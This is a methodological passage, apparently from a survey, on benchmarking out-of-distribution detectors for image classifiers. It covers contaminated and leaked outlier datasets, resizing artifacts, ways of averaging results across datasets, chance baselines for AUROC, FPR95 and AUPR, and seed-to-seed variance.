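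Detectors that fit many numbers need at least one test in which the whole test dataset is new. Triplets and leave-one-out tuning both provide this, but they can give different rankings. Lee and Kang varied the number of outlier datasets used for fitting and averaged over every possible choice. With one fitting dataset this is OD-test's triplet average, with AUROC in place of accuracy, and with the largest number it is leave-one-out. The held-out AUROC of the linear fits on distances was:

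| Fitting datasets | ImageNet, sorted | ImageNet, unsorted | CIFAR-100, sorted | CIFAR-100, unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.27 | 84.80 | 76.40 | 67.02 |
| 2 | 88.72 | 87.90 | 78.37 | 70.56 |
| 3 | 88.85 | 89.34 | 79.27 | 72.93 |
| 4 | 88.94 | 90.11 | 79.73 | 74.59 |
| 5 | – | – | 80.02 | 76.12 |

On ImageNet, sorted distances beat unsorted ones by 3.5 points with triplets but trail them by 1.2 points with leave-one-out. The triplet ranking applies to a developer who has a single outlier dataset, and the leave-one-out ranking to one who has collected several. OD-test's near-perfect binary classifier dropped to 68% accuracy on a third dataset, but it had only one outlier dataset to learn from, so the drop would probably be smaller with a varied collection.

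The table also suggests that the size of the inflation depends on how few outlier datasets these benchmarks have. For the unsorted distances, the fourth fitting dataset still added 0.77 points on ImageNet, and the fifth added 1.53 on CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang argue that more datasets of the same kind won't solve the problem, because a fit that can identify classes keeps pointing towards something the other datasets don't share. The unsorted fit's cosine stayed well below that of the sorted fit, but rose with every added dataset, from 0.355 to 0.439 on ImageNet. Five or six datasets are too few to tell whether it would level off at 0.5 or keep rising with twenty.

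## Which datasets can serve as outliers

Adding outlier datasets to a benchmark helps only if they are suitable, and several popular ones aren't. A suitable dataset contains no objects from the ID classes and no image-processing artifacts that distinguish it from the ID data. The backbone and the detector must not have learned from it. It should also resemble data a deployed system could encounter.

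### ID classes among the outliers

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each common outlier dataset for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as an outlier only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background.

| Outlier dataset | Images that show an ID class |
|---|---|
| Places (a 50-class subset) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
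| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these overlaps involve whole classes. Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay, an overlap that can be caught by comparing class names. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which belong to ImageNet's mushroom class. Other overlaps are accidental. For example, a picture in the "striped" class of Textures may show a zebra, which comparing class names can't catch.

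If c is the share of hidden ID images in an outlier dataset, the reported AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true outliers}} + c\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{hidden ID}}$$

If a detector scores the ID images hidden in an outlier set like any other ID images, its AUROC on them is 0.5. Even if it perfectly separates the true outliers from the ID test images, its reported AUROC is only 1 − c/2, where c is the fraction of the outlier set that is ID. This limits it to 0.70 on Places and 0.79 on SSB-hard.

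Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A scores 0.90 on true outliers and 0.50 on hidden ID images, while detector B scores 0.85 and 0.65 because it misses ID objects in the background and flags those images as outliers. At SSB-hard's contamination rate of 41.6%, A scores 0.73 overall and B scores 0.77. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a real case in which a vision transformer recognises a pole beside a desert road and accepts the image, which is scored as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and rejects the image, which is scored as correct. Removing such images from Species lowered the transformer's FPR95 (ID positive) by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector but only 25.6 with softmax, so the contamination had hidden part of Mahalanobis's advantage.

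One could object that a detector should flag a photograph of an unknown bat with oranges in the background, because it mainly shows the bat. Leaving such images out of the test avoids the dispute.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to exclude objects that belong to ImageNet classes. They took candidate classes mostly from existing datasets and dropped any that an ImageNet keyword could cover. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because "orangutan" is a keyword, although the scientific name beside it refers only to the Bornean species. They then inspected every image, with a vision transformer's five most likely ImageNet classes on screen as a reminder. They removed images in which an in-distribution object was partly visible or might be present, and images that didn't show the outlier object itself, such as those of animal tracks. This left 5,879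 images in 64 classes. They chose the classes to be varied and difficult, so NINCO isn't a random sample of unknown objects.

OpenOOD v1.5 removes class overlap from only some of its outlier datasets. Its CIFAR benchmarks leave out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with CIFAR's classes, but its ImageNet near-OOD score averages NINCO with SSB-hard. If the 41.6% estimate for SSB-hard is right, a detector that makes no real mistakes would get about 90% on that average. The estimate comes from 400 images, so it could be off by about five points.

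Object detection has the same problem. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found people and dining tables, both ID classes, in the outlier images of the field's standard benchmark. They removed the labelled cases automatically, then checked the remaining images by hand.

### Traces of image processing

*CSI*, the paper that introduced the contrastive training method of that name, shows how easily a detector can succeed without recognising anything. *CSI* (2020) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and compares the total with the average for the training images:

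$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad S(x) = \big|\,\text{TV}(x) - \overline{\text{TV}}_{\text{train}}\,\big|$$

With CIFAR-10 as the source, this score gets an AUROC of 95.70% on the widely used resized version of LSUN and 90.53% on resized ImageNet images. Faulty resizing left both sets full of artificial noise. On new, properly resized versions, the AUROC falls to 44.13% for LSUN and 52.76% for ImageNet. The score also gets 85.88% on SVHN, so a high AUROC on SVHN is weak evidence that a detector relies on what an image shows.

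The new versions contain different photographs as well, so *CSI* doesn't isolate the effect of resizing. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) does, by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN images with several interpolation methods. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies single pixels and leaves jagged edges, while bilinear and bicubic interpolation blend several pixels. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with ID positive, for a CIFAR-10 network:

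| Detector | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| AMP (the paper's own method) | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 |

GRAM goes from first to last because of the resizing method alone.

Networks can also recognise a dataset of larger images without using its subject matter. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) trained networks to recognise which web image collection a picture came from. It shrank each image to 224×224 pixels, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. One network identified the collection from these differences 88.46% of the time, compared with 84.21% from the ordinary images. The paper attributes this result to distortions from resizing, but the differences also contain the fine detail that shrinking removes, which could vary between collections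 for other reasons.

Experimenters can reduce the risk by resizing the original files with a blending method and publishing the code. They can also run the pixel score as an extra detector, since a high result means the test doesn't require recognising objects.

### Outliers the model has already seen

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) describes a leak of outliers into the training data. The paper tests a detector that switches off parts of a document classifier and measures how the classifier's internal features change. When the outliers were memos from a collection of scanned documents, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing.

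The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector had used them too when it learned what normal documents look like. It therefore treated memos as familiar, which was correct, but the test counted this as an error. Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the classifier and refitted the detectors:

| | Memos left in | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
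| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier trained with outlier labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The correction required 35 fine-tuned models. Twenty were document models, five for each of four held-out classes, and 15 were text models trained on newsgroup posts. On the other three document classes, the perturbation detector scored between 0.818 and 0.891.

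The last row of the table leads to a quick check. A network trained on memos has learned to separate them from other documents, so a linear classifier with labels finds them easily, while detectors without labels score them as normal. Balachandran's rule flags a test if the labelled classifier scores at least 0.95 and the better of two unlabelled detectors, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, scores below 0.65. In trials on CIFAR networks, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests. These rates are rough because all 52 trials used the same four networks.

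The thresholds alone can't prove a leak, because clean outliers can also be hard to detect. The one false alarm was a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. A more reliable test is to drop the suspect class from the detector's fitting data, without retraining the network, and see whether detection recovers. In the 20 trials of this test, the best unlabelled AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.78 with the class included and from 0.81 to 1.00 without it. Dropping the class diagnoses the leak but doesn't fully repair the experiment, because the network has still trained on that class.

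Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard dataset pairs, and it flagged only the same CIFAR pair. This type of leak is therefore mainly a risk for people who split one dataset into known and unknown classes.

Pretraining makes it harder to decide which images are new to a network. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10. They tested a softmax-based detector on resized LSUN, which looks unlike the pretraining images, and on ImageNet-30, which contains new images of classes from pretraining.

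| Pretraining | ID accuracy (%) | AUROC on LSUN (%) | AUROC on ImageNet-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 90.73 | 90.34 | 95.77 |
| BYOL | 92.15 | 88.40 | 86.02 |
| SwAV | 91.93 | 86.52 | 81.05 |
| MoCo v2 | 90.42 | 87.57 | 69.39 |

Familiar outliers were easier to detect than LSUN images after pretraining with labels, but harder after the other three kinds of pretraining. According to Miyai and colleagues, pretraining with labels packs each ImageNet class into a tight cluster away from the CIFAR classes, while the other methods scatter the images, so that some land in regions the classifier assigns to CIFAR classes.

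Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Li and colleagues compared 54 models on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. AUROC rose sharply for models whose pretraining included similar images, while ID accuracy barely changed. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that ImageNet-21K pretraining helped, but the gain was not noticeably larger on NINCO classes that appear in ImageNet-21K, so much of it may come from better features in general.

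For models that learn from web data, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, it may be impossible to check whether the training data included the outliers. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that most leading vision-language models are closed or released only as weights, so outsiders can't inspect the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) avoids the problem by defining an outlier for a CLIP-based detector as any image whose class isn't on the list of ID class names, whatever the model saw in pretraining.

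This definition suits a system that has to reject everything not on its list, but a good result under it doesn't show that the detector can handle inputs unfamiliar to the model. To test that, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends specialised data, such as pathology slides or satellite images. These are less likely to resemble the pretraining data, but many such datasets are public and could be in a web crawl. Images made after the model's training are safer, although it may have been trained on other images of the same objects.

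### Inputs a deployed system could meet

An outlier dataset can be clean and new to the model but still irrelevant. Handwritten digits meet the first three conditions for testing a wildlife camera's classifier, but the camera is unlikely to photograph any. A black image is a more relevant outlier because the camera could easily produce one if something covers the lens.

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of simple synthetic images to NINCO, including plain black, white and grey ones. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. With one pretrained ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis detector did well on NINCO's photographs but accepted every black, white and grey image, a fault that photographs alone would not have revealed. Softmax on the same network rejected them all.

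The AUROC in the standard object-detection benchmark also leaves out unknown objects that the underlying model misses, because the detectors score only the boxes that the model draws. Montoya and colleagues found that one model drew no boxes on 59% of the images in one outlier set. They count the missed objects as well, because a car that ignores an unknown animal on the road is as dangerous as one that mistakes it for something else.

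### Near and far

Zhang and colleagues sorted outlier datasets into near and far. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they sorted them by what the images show. They considered ImageNet's 1,000 classes too diverse for this, so they sorted by how well detectors did on each dataset and called the harder ones near.

Grouping outlier datasets by difficulty is partly circular. If a dataset is called near-OOD because detectors do badly on it, then detectors will do worse on near-OOD data by construction, and this result can't show that similarity causes the difficulty. ID images hidden in an outlier dataset also lower AUROC, so contamination may have helped put SSB-hard in the near group.

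An earlier version of Balachandran's study reported that the gap between the labelled classifier and the best unlabelled detector grew as outliers came closer to the ID data, with a correlation of −0.79 between distance and gap. Balachandran retracted this result because the measure of distance was itself a detection score. With a distance from a separate network, the correlation was −0.035.

Choosing outlier images by a detector's scores can bias the ranking of detectors. ImageNet-O, for example, contains only images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident. This puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage as a detector, especially on networks similar to that ResNet-50.

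Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure distance with CLIP instead. They compute four distances between each outlier dataset and the source, two from the overall distributions of image features and two that also use the ID classes, then use a clustering algorithm to sort the datasets into near, mid and far groups. For three of the distances, the order of the datasets was similar across three versions of CLIP. It was unstable for the fourth, which is based on class names. SVHN is in the mid group for CIFAR and the far group for Tiny ImageNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues call it far for CIFAR. Measured distance is the best of the three options for testing whether similarity makes detection harder, as long as the detectors being compared don't also use CLIP.

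In object detection, Montoya and colleagues found that models located near outliers (unknown objects that resemble known ones) more easily than other unknown objects, but confused them with known classes more often.

### Combining results from many datasets

The best detector often changes from one dataset to the next. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of source and outlier datasets, with one network design and no tuning on outliers. Mahalanobis beat softmax on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, so the title slightly overstates how much the ranking varies. But with only a tenth of the training images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on just three pairs, probably because it needs many images to estimate its covariance matrix.

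They also built two small artificial examples to show why no rule is best in every case. In one, the outliers lie far from both the ID points and the boundary between classes, so softmax gives them high confidence and gets an AUROC of 0%, while a nearest-neighbour distance gets 100%. In the other, the outliers lie near the boundary, close to a few stray ID points, and softmax gets 100% while the distance gets 32.5%.

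De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues found larger reversals in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (July 2026). They tested seven zero-shot detectors, which use a model like CLIP without retraining it, on 17 source datasets, including birds, food, satellite images, sketches and digits. Most of the detectors compare an image only with the names of the ID classes. MCM applies a softmax to the resulting similarity scores, GL-MCM also compares parts of the image, and NegLabel adds thousands of unrelated words and checks whether the image matches those better. Mahalanobis also uses some unlabelled ID images.

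The table gives four summaries of FPR95 (ID positive, lower is better). De la Jara and colleagues report the plain means and worst cases. The group means and ranks are calculated from their rounded figures for each source, using their five dataset families as the groups.

| Detector | Plain mean | Mean by group | Worst case | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 34.9 | 36.6 | 96 | 2.4 |
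| NegLabel | 36.5 | 37.1 | 89 | 2.7 |
| Maximum logit | 51.3 | 50.5 | 100 | 4.1 |
| GL-MCM | 52.4 | 49.8 | 96 | 3.3 |
| MCM | 55.8 | 54.6 | 98 | 4.4 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 63.7 | 61.9 | 98 | 5.3 |
| Energy | 68.1 | 68.7 | 100 | 5.8 |

Mahalanobis accepts the smallest share of outliers on average, but NegLabel has the best worst case. Mahalanobis accepts almost no outliers when the source is satellite images or digits, but it accepts 96% when the source is ImageNet-1K. NegLabel accepts 47% on ImageNet-1K and does worst on CIFAR-100, where it accepts 89%.

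These figures cover 16 sources. De la Jara and colleagues left out the seventeenth, a texture dataset, because the outliers included images from it. For most of the other sources, they used the same pool of ImageNet outliers and didn't remove classes that a source shares with the pool, so they call these tests stress tests. This overlap may partly explain some of the very high error rates.

A plain mean across datasets gives more weight to types of data that have many datasets, as OD-test's average does. Pooling the images is usually worse, because a large dataset can dominate the result. If OpenOOD's near-OOD images for ImageNet were pooled, SSB-hard would supply 89% of them and NINCO the rest.

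Averaging within groups first prevents five kinds of drawing from counting five times, and it moves GL-MCM ahead of maximum logit in the table. But a dataset alone in its group gets a lot of weight. De la Jara and colleagues' main average for five of the sources gives ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST a third of the weight each. Mahalanobis has an FPR95 of 0.2% on MNIST, and its average is 40.0%, but would be 47.9% if all five sources counted equally.

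Mean rank stops one dataset with very large differences from dominating the results, and it allows comparisons across metrics with different scales. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use it with statistical tests to find groups of detectors that their data can't separate. However, mean rank doesn't reflect the size of each difference, and it depends on which other detectors are in the study. NegLabel beats Mahalanobis on seven sources, loses on five and ties on four, so it would have the better mean rank if the study compared only those two detectors. With all seven detectors, Mahalanobis has the better mean rank because NegLabel comes last on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

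A detector's worst result across outlier datasets matters most when a developer doesn't know where a system will run and a single failure would be serious. Adding datasets to a benchmark can only worsen this result or leave it unchanged, so it is a fair comparison only between detectors tested on the same datasets. The datasets also need to be clean, since one contaminated dataset can determine the worst result for every detector.

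The mean and the worst case together are more informative than either alone, and results for each class can add more detail. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that maximum logit had a better mean than softmax with one vision transformer, but the improvement came mainly from classes that were already easy to detect.

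## What a detector with no information would score

Interpreting a detector's score requires the chance baseline, the score that a detector with no information would get on the same test. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, but an FPR95 of 50% is much better than guessing. An AUPR of 50% could be either, depending on the proportion of outliers in the test set.

### Deriving the chance values

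A detector has no information if its scores have the same distribution for ID inputs and outliers. A random number generator is the simplest example. At any threshold, such a detector flags the same share q of each class, apart from sampling error. Let π be the share of outliers in the test set, with outliers as the positive class.

A detector with no information has an accuracy of πq + (1 − π)(1 − q). If the classes are balanced, π is 0.5 and the accuracy is 0.5 for every q.

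A detector with no information has an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of how many outliers and ID inputs are in the test set, because a random outlier and a random ID input are equally likely to have the higher score.

A detector with no information has an FPR95 of 95%, because a threshold that catches 95% of the positives also flags 95% of the negatives. An FPR95 of 80% is therefore better than guessing, even though it looks bad.

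Its precision is the same at every threshold:

$$\frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi) q} = \pi$$

The precision-recall curve is therefore flat, and the area under it is π. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives the same value for a random medical test.

| Metric | Chance | Perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced classes | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
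| FPR95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| AUPR | Share of positives | 1 |

Running random scores through the evaluation code is an easy way to check it. Giving every input the same score is another good check. AUROC should still be 0.5, but software that breaks ties by file order can return 0 or 1 if all the outliers come last. FPR95 should be 100%, because no threshold can separate identical scores.

### AUPR and the share of positives

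The ImageNet-1K benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has 45,000 ID test images, and its two near-OOD datasets differ greatly in size:

| Test outliers | Images | Chance AUPR, OOD positive | Chance AUPR, ID positive | Accuracy from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 0.116 | 0.884 | 88.4% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 0.521 | 0.479 | 47.9% |

With outliers as positives, an AUPR of 0.50 is more than four times the chance value on NINCO but slightly below chance on SSB-hard. Someone who saw 0.50 for both would probably think the detector did equally well on them.

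Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided this problem by printing the chance value beside every AUROC and AUPR. In one experiment, they trained a part-of-speech tagging network on newspaper text and used weblogs as the outliers. The AUROC was 61%. AUPR was 88% with ID as the positive class, where chance was 86%, and 30% with outliers as the positive class, where chance was 14%, so the lower AUPR was further above chance.

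*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, reports the harmonic mean of the two AUPRs because each is hard to interpret when the classes are unbalanced. The harmonic mean's chance value is 2π(1 − π), which is about 0.50 for SSB-hard and 0.20 for NINCO. It is the same whichever class is treated as positive, but it still depends on the class sizes.

### Why OD-test balanced its classes

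A detector that accepts every image as in-distribution, without examining any, gets 88.4% accuracy on NINCO. Shafaei and colleagues used equal numbers of inliers and outliers in their own evaluation so that a method relying only on how common outliers are could not beat random prediction.

Balancing also gives all 308 triplets the same chance value, so their average is easier to interpret. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in OD-test, while MNIST supplies 70,000 outliers and NotMNIST 18,600. If Shafaei and colleagues had used all of these images, a detector that rejected everything would have scored 87.5% against MNIST and 65.0% against NotMNIST.

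Balancing NINCO in this way would mean discarding 39,121 ID images. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) keeps every image and gives the two error rates equal weight instead:

$$\text{detection error} = \min_{\lambda} \left\{ \tfrac{1}{2} P(\text{flag an ID input}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(\text{accept an outlier}) \right\}$$

This formula uses the threshold that scores best on the test images. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that some papers do this, while others set the threshold to reach a given true positive rate. At a fixed threshold, guessing has a balanced accuracy of 50%. If the experimenter picks the best threshold after seeing the test results, guessing averages about 54% with 100 images per class and 50.4% with 10,000.

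### How far guessing strays from 0.5

A guessing detector rarely gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on a finite test set. With two ID inputs and two outliers, there are six equally likely ways to order the classes, and they give AUROCs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.32. For m ID inputs and n outliers, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

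*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) gives this formula and a normal approximation for large test sets.

| ID inputs | Outliers | Standard error | Range of about 95% of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.420–0.580 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.475–0.525 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.492–0.508 |
| 45,000 | 5,879 (NINCO) | 0.004 | 0.492–0.508 |

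The smaller class largely determines the error. With NINCO, even an unlimited supply of ID images would reduce it only from 0.0040 to 0.0038.

The formula works for any continuous distribution of scores, as long as both classes share it and the inputs are independent, a condition that *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) makes explicit. Consecutive frames of a video are not independent, so 10,000 frames can carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent images. The formula doesn't give an error bar for a detector that does better than chance. It also leaves out the variation between networks and datasets, which an interval over many experiments has to include.

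Hendrycks and Gimpel used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is based on the same null distribution, to show that their AUROCs differed from chance. On large test sets, even very weak detectors can pass this test. With 10,000 images per class, an AUROC of 0.51 is more than two standard errors above chance, but a detector that weak is useless.

An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove that the scores contain no information. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Their AUROC is 0.5, but using the distance from the shared mean as the score would raise it to 0.98. OD-test's autoencoder rule, which rejects unusually low and unusually high reconstruction errors, can use this kind of difference. The usual formula for the AUROC's standard error also gives too small a value here.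 With 1,000 samples per class, it gives 0.0129, while Grendár measured a standard deviation of 0.0155.

### When chance has to be measured

The derivation assumes that ID inputs and outliers differ only in being ID or outliers. This is false in an experiment from *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which tested detectors on a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault begins at step 166. One way to score a detector is to check whether its scores are higher after the fault begins than before.

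On episodes with no fault, the same before-and-after comparison gave an AUROC of 0.812 for a detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge and 0.376 for one based on the density of familiar states. There was nothing to detect, but both detectors' scores drifted as the episode went on.

Mittag and colleagues therefore compared scores after a fault with scores from the same time steps in fault-free episodes. The divergence detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539. This comparison also balances the classes, which lowers the chance AUPR from 0.668 to 0.5.

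An image benchmark could include a similar control by treating ImageNet-V2, a newly collected sample of ImageNet's own classes, as an outlier dataset and computing the AUROC. A result well above 0.5 would mean the detector responds to something other than new classes, such as how the photographs were collected or how hard they are to classify.

### The best of many guesses

A paper that reports the best of many detectors should compare it with the best of the same number of random guessers. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate this baseline for accuracy. On 100 examples with two possible answers, one guesser averages 50%, but the best of ten averages 57.5%. With 1,000 examples, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average that much.

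They applied the baseline to language models, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts for each task. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

The same calculation for AUROC, using the normal approximation and assuming independent guesses, gives these average best scores:

| Guessing detectors | 100 images per class | 10,000 images per class |
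|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.506 |
| 40 | 0.588 | 0.509 |
| 100 | 0.603 | 0.510 |

OpenOOD v1.5 compares roughly 40 methods, but its test sets are large enough that this kind of luck hardly matters. It matters much more with a small medical dataset, or when 100 validation outliers are used to choose among dozens of settings for a detector. Variants of one detector usually give similar scores, so the best of 40 variants gains less from luck than the best of 40 independent guesses.

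The higher baseline applies only to the data used to choose the setting. If the developer chooses a setting on validation outliers and tests it once on new ones, the chance score on that test is 0.5 again.

### Scores below chance

An AUROC of 0.38 is as far from chance as 0.62, but in the wrong direction, because the detector tends to rate outliers as more familiar than ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 38.22% on ImageNet-200's far-OOD data for RankFeat, a 2022 detector that removes the strongest component of the network's features before scoring. The standard deviation over three training runs was 3.85 points. With thousands of ID and OOD images, sampling error can't explain a score nearly 12 points below chance.

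A reversed sign in the code could explain a below-chance score, but that error should affect every test. RankFeat scored 75.87% on CIFAR-10's far-OOD data and 56.92% on ImageNet-200's near-OOD data, so whether it ranks outliers above or below in-distribution data seems to depend on the network and the outliers.

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) uses similar reasoning to rule out a sign error. It examines a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how much the image's features change, on the assumption that generated images change more than photographs. At one noise level, images from two of seven generators changed less than photographs, and images from the other five changed more. A sign error would have reversed the results for all seven. At a lower noise level, images from all seven changed more than photographs, though one generator's AUROC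 was only 0.534. A second run with separate code and fresh noise gave almost the same scores.

Contaminated data can also cause a score below chance. Hidden ID images usually only move the AUROC towards 0.5, but outliers that leak into the detector's fitting data can reduce it to below 0.5, as with Balachandran's 0.326 on memos.

Density models can also fail by rejecting ID images more often than outliers. OD-test's PixelCNN++ did this in the settings where it did worse than guessing. If it rejected 5% of ID images and only 2% of outliers, for example, its accuracy would be 48.5%. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that the model's probabilities are unreliable far from its training data.

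The simplicity of some outliers may be another cause. Predicting the next pixel is easy on a plain background, so a simple image can get a higher probability than the photographs the model learned from. In OD-test, the MNIST model needed 0.89 bits per pixel value to encode new digits, while the CIFAR-10 model needed 2.98 for new photographs. These figures come from different models, so they show that digits are easier to predict but not that the CIFAR-10 model would assign them a higher probability than photographs.

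Reversing RankFeat's score would turn 38.22% into 61.78%, but doing so after seeing this result would be tuning on the test outliers. Reversal would also lower the near-OOD result for the same backbones from 56.92% to 43.08%. Choosing the better direction for each dataset would hide this problem, and that choice isn't available in deployment, where the kind of outlier isn't known in advance.

Choosing the score's direction after seeing the test results also raises the average AUROC of a detector that guesses at random, from 0.50 to 0.53 with 100 images per class. Developers can legitimately choose the direction using validation outliers, as long as they keep it for every test.

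### Simple detectors to report beside chance

Most published detectors beat guessing, so comparing them with chance doesn't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues tested 19 post-hoc detectors besides maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-200. On near-OOD data, all 19 scored above 50%, but only softmax with an adjusted temperature, at 83.69%, beat plain softmax's 83.34%. On far-OOD data, ten of the 19 beat plain softmax. A new detector that needs more computation or data than plain softmax should at least beat it on the same backbone.

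A second useful reference is a score with no constant fitted to outliers, because comparing against it shows whether fitting helped. Lee and Kang's linear fit on all the CIFAR-100 features did worse on held-out outlier datasets than their unfitted VarRatio, although it would have looked like a success if compared only with chance. The developer has to choose the reference score before seeing the test outliers, since otherwise the choice is itself tuned to them.

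The third reference is a detector that uses only trivial image statistics, such as the pixel score from *CSI*. Checking whether an image contains any colour would separate CIFAR-10 from MNIST almost perfectly. In OD-test, the raw-pixel nearest neighbour beat even the five-network DeepEnsemble on average.

A trivial detector is most informative when its results are reported separately for each test dataset. A low AUROC doesn't rule out other shortcuts, because the detector may have used the wrong statistic.

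Simple baselines can also expose mistakes in an experiment early. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026), a study of models that predict whether people want a room warmer or cooler, adds a predictor that always chooses the most common answer and two random predictors. These baselines help distinguish real improvements from the effect of unbalanced classes.

### Whether to rescale scores so that chance is zero

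Any of these metrics can be rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect detector gets 1:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{perfect} - \text{chance}}$$

Each metric can be rescaled so that a detector with no information scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. For AUROC, the rescaled score is 2·AUROC − 1, which *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) calls the Gini index. For FPR95, it is 1 − FPR95/0.95.

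Rescaling helps most with AUPR, because the chance score changes with the dataset. With outliers as positives, an AUPR of 0.60 becomes 0.55 on NINCO but only 0.16 on SSB-hard. Scores below chance become negative, which makes them easy to spot.

But rescaled AUPR still depends on the class sizes. In the ten-input example at the start, going from balanced classes to five ID inputs for every outlier lowers the same detector's rescaled AUPR from 0.71 to 0.56. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) describes a related problem in detecting a classifier's mistakes, where AUPR can rise either because detection improves or because the classifier makes more mistakes.

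Rescaling can also change which detector has the best average. One point of raw AUPR on SSB-hard becomes 2.1 rescaled points, while one point on NINCO becomes 1.1. An average of rescaled scores therefore gives SSB-hard nearly twice as much weight as NINCO, only because of its size.

Rescaling AUROC doesn't change the ranking of detectors or the order of their averages, and it makes the results harder to compare with earlier papers. It also makes differences look larger to readers who compare scores as ratios, since AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.70 become 0.20 and 0.40.

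Mittag and colleagues instead subtract the AUROC measured on fault-free episodes from the raw AUROC and add 0.5. They recommend reporting the result beside the raw AUROC as a check for drifting scores. It makes sense to report rescaled AUPR beside the raw AUPR too. The simplest table, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used, lists the raw score beside its chance value, so readers can do the subtraction themselves.

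## How much results vary between networks, and how many runs that calls for

A detector can score well above chance on one network and no better than chance on another that differs only in its random seed. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten different seeds and ran a nearest-neighbour detector on each network, with SVHN as the outliers. The highest AUROC was 50.02 points above the lowest. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, the lowest must have been below 50%. The standard deviation of the ten networks' classification accuracy was only about 0.3 points.

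### What can change when someone repeats an experiment

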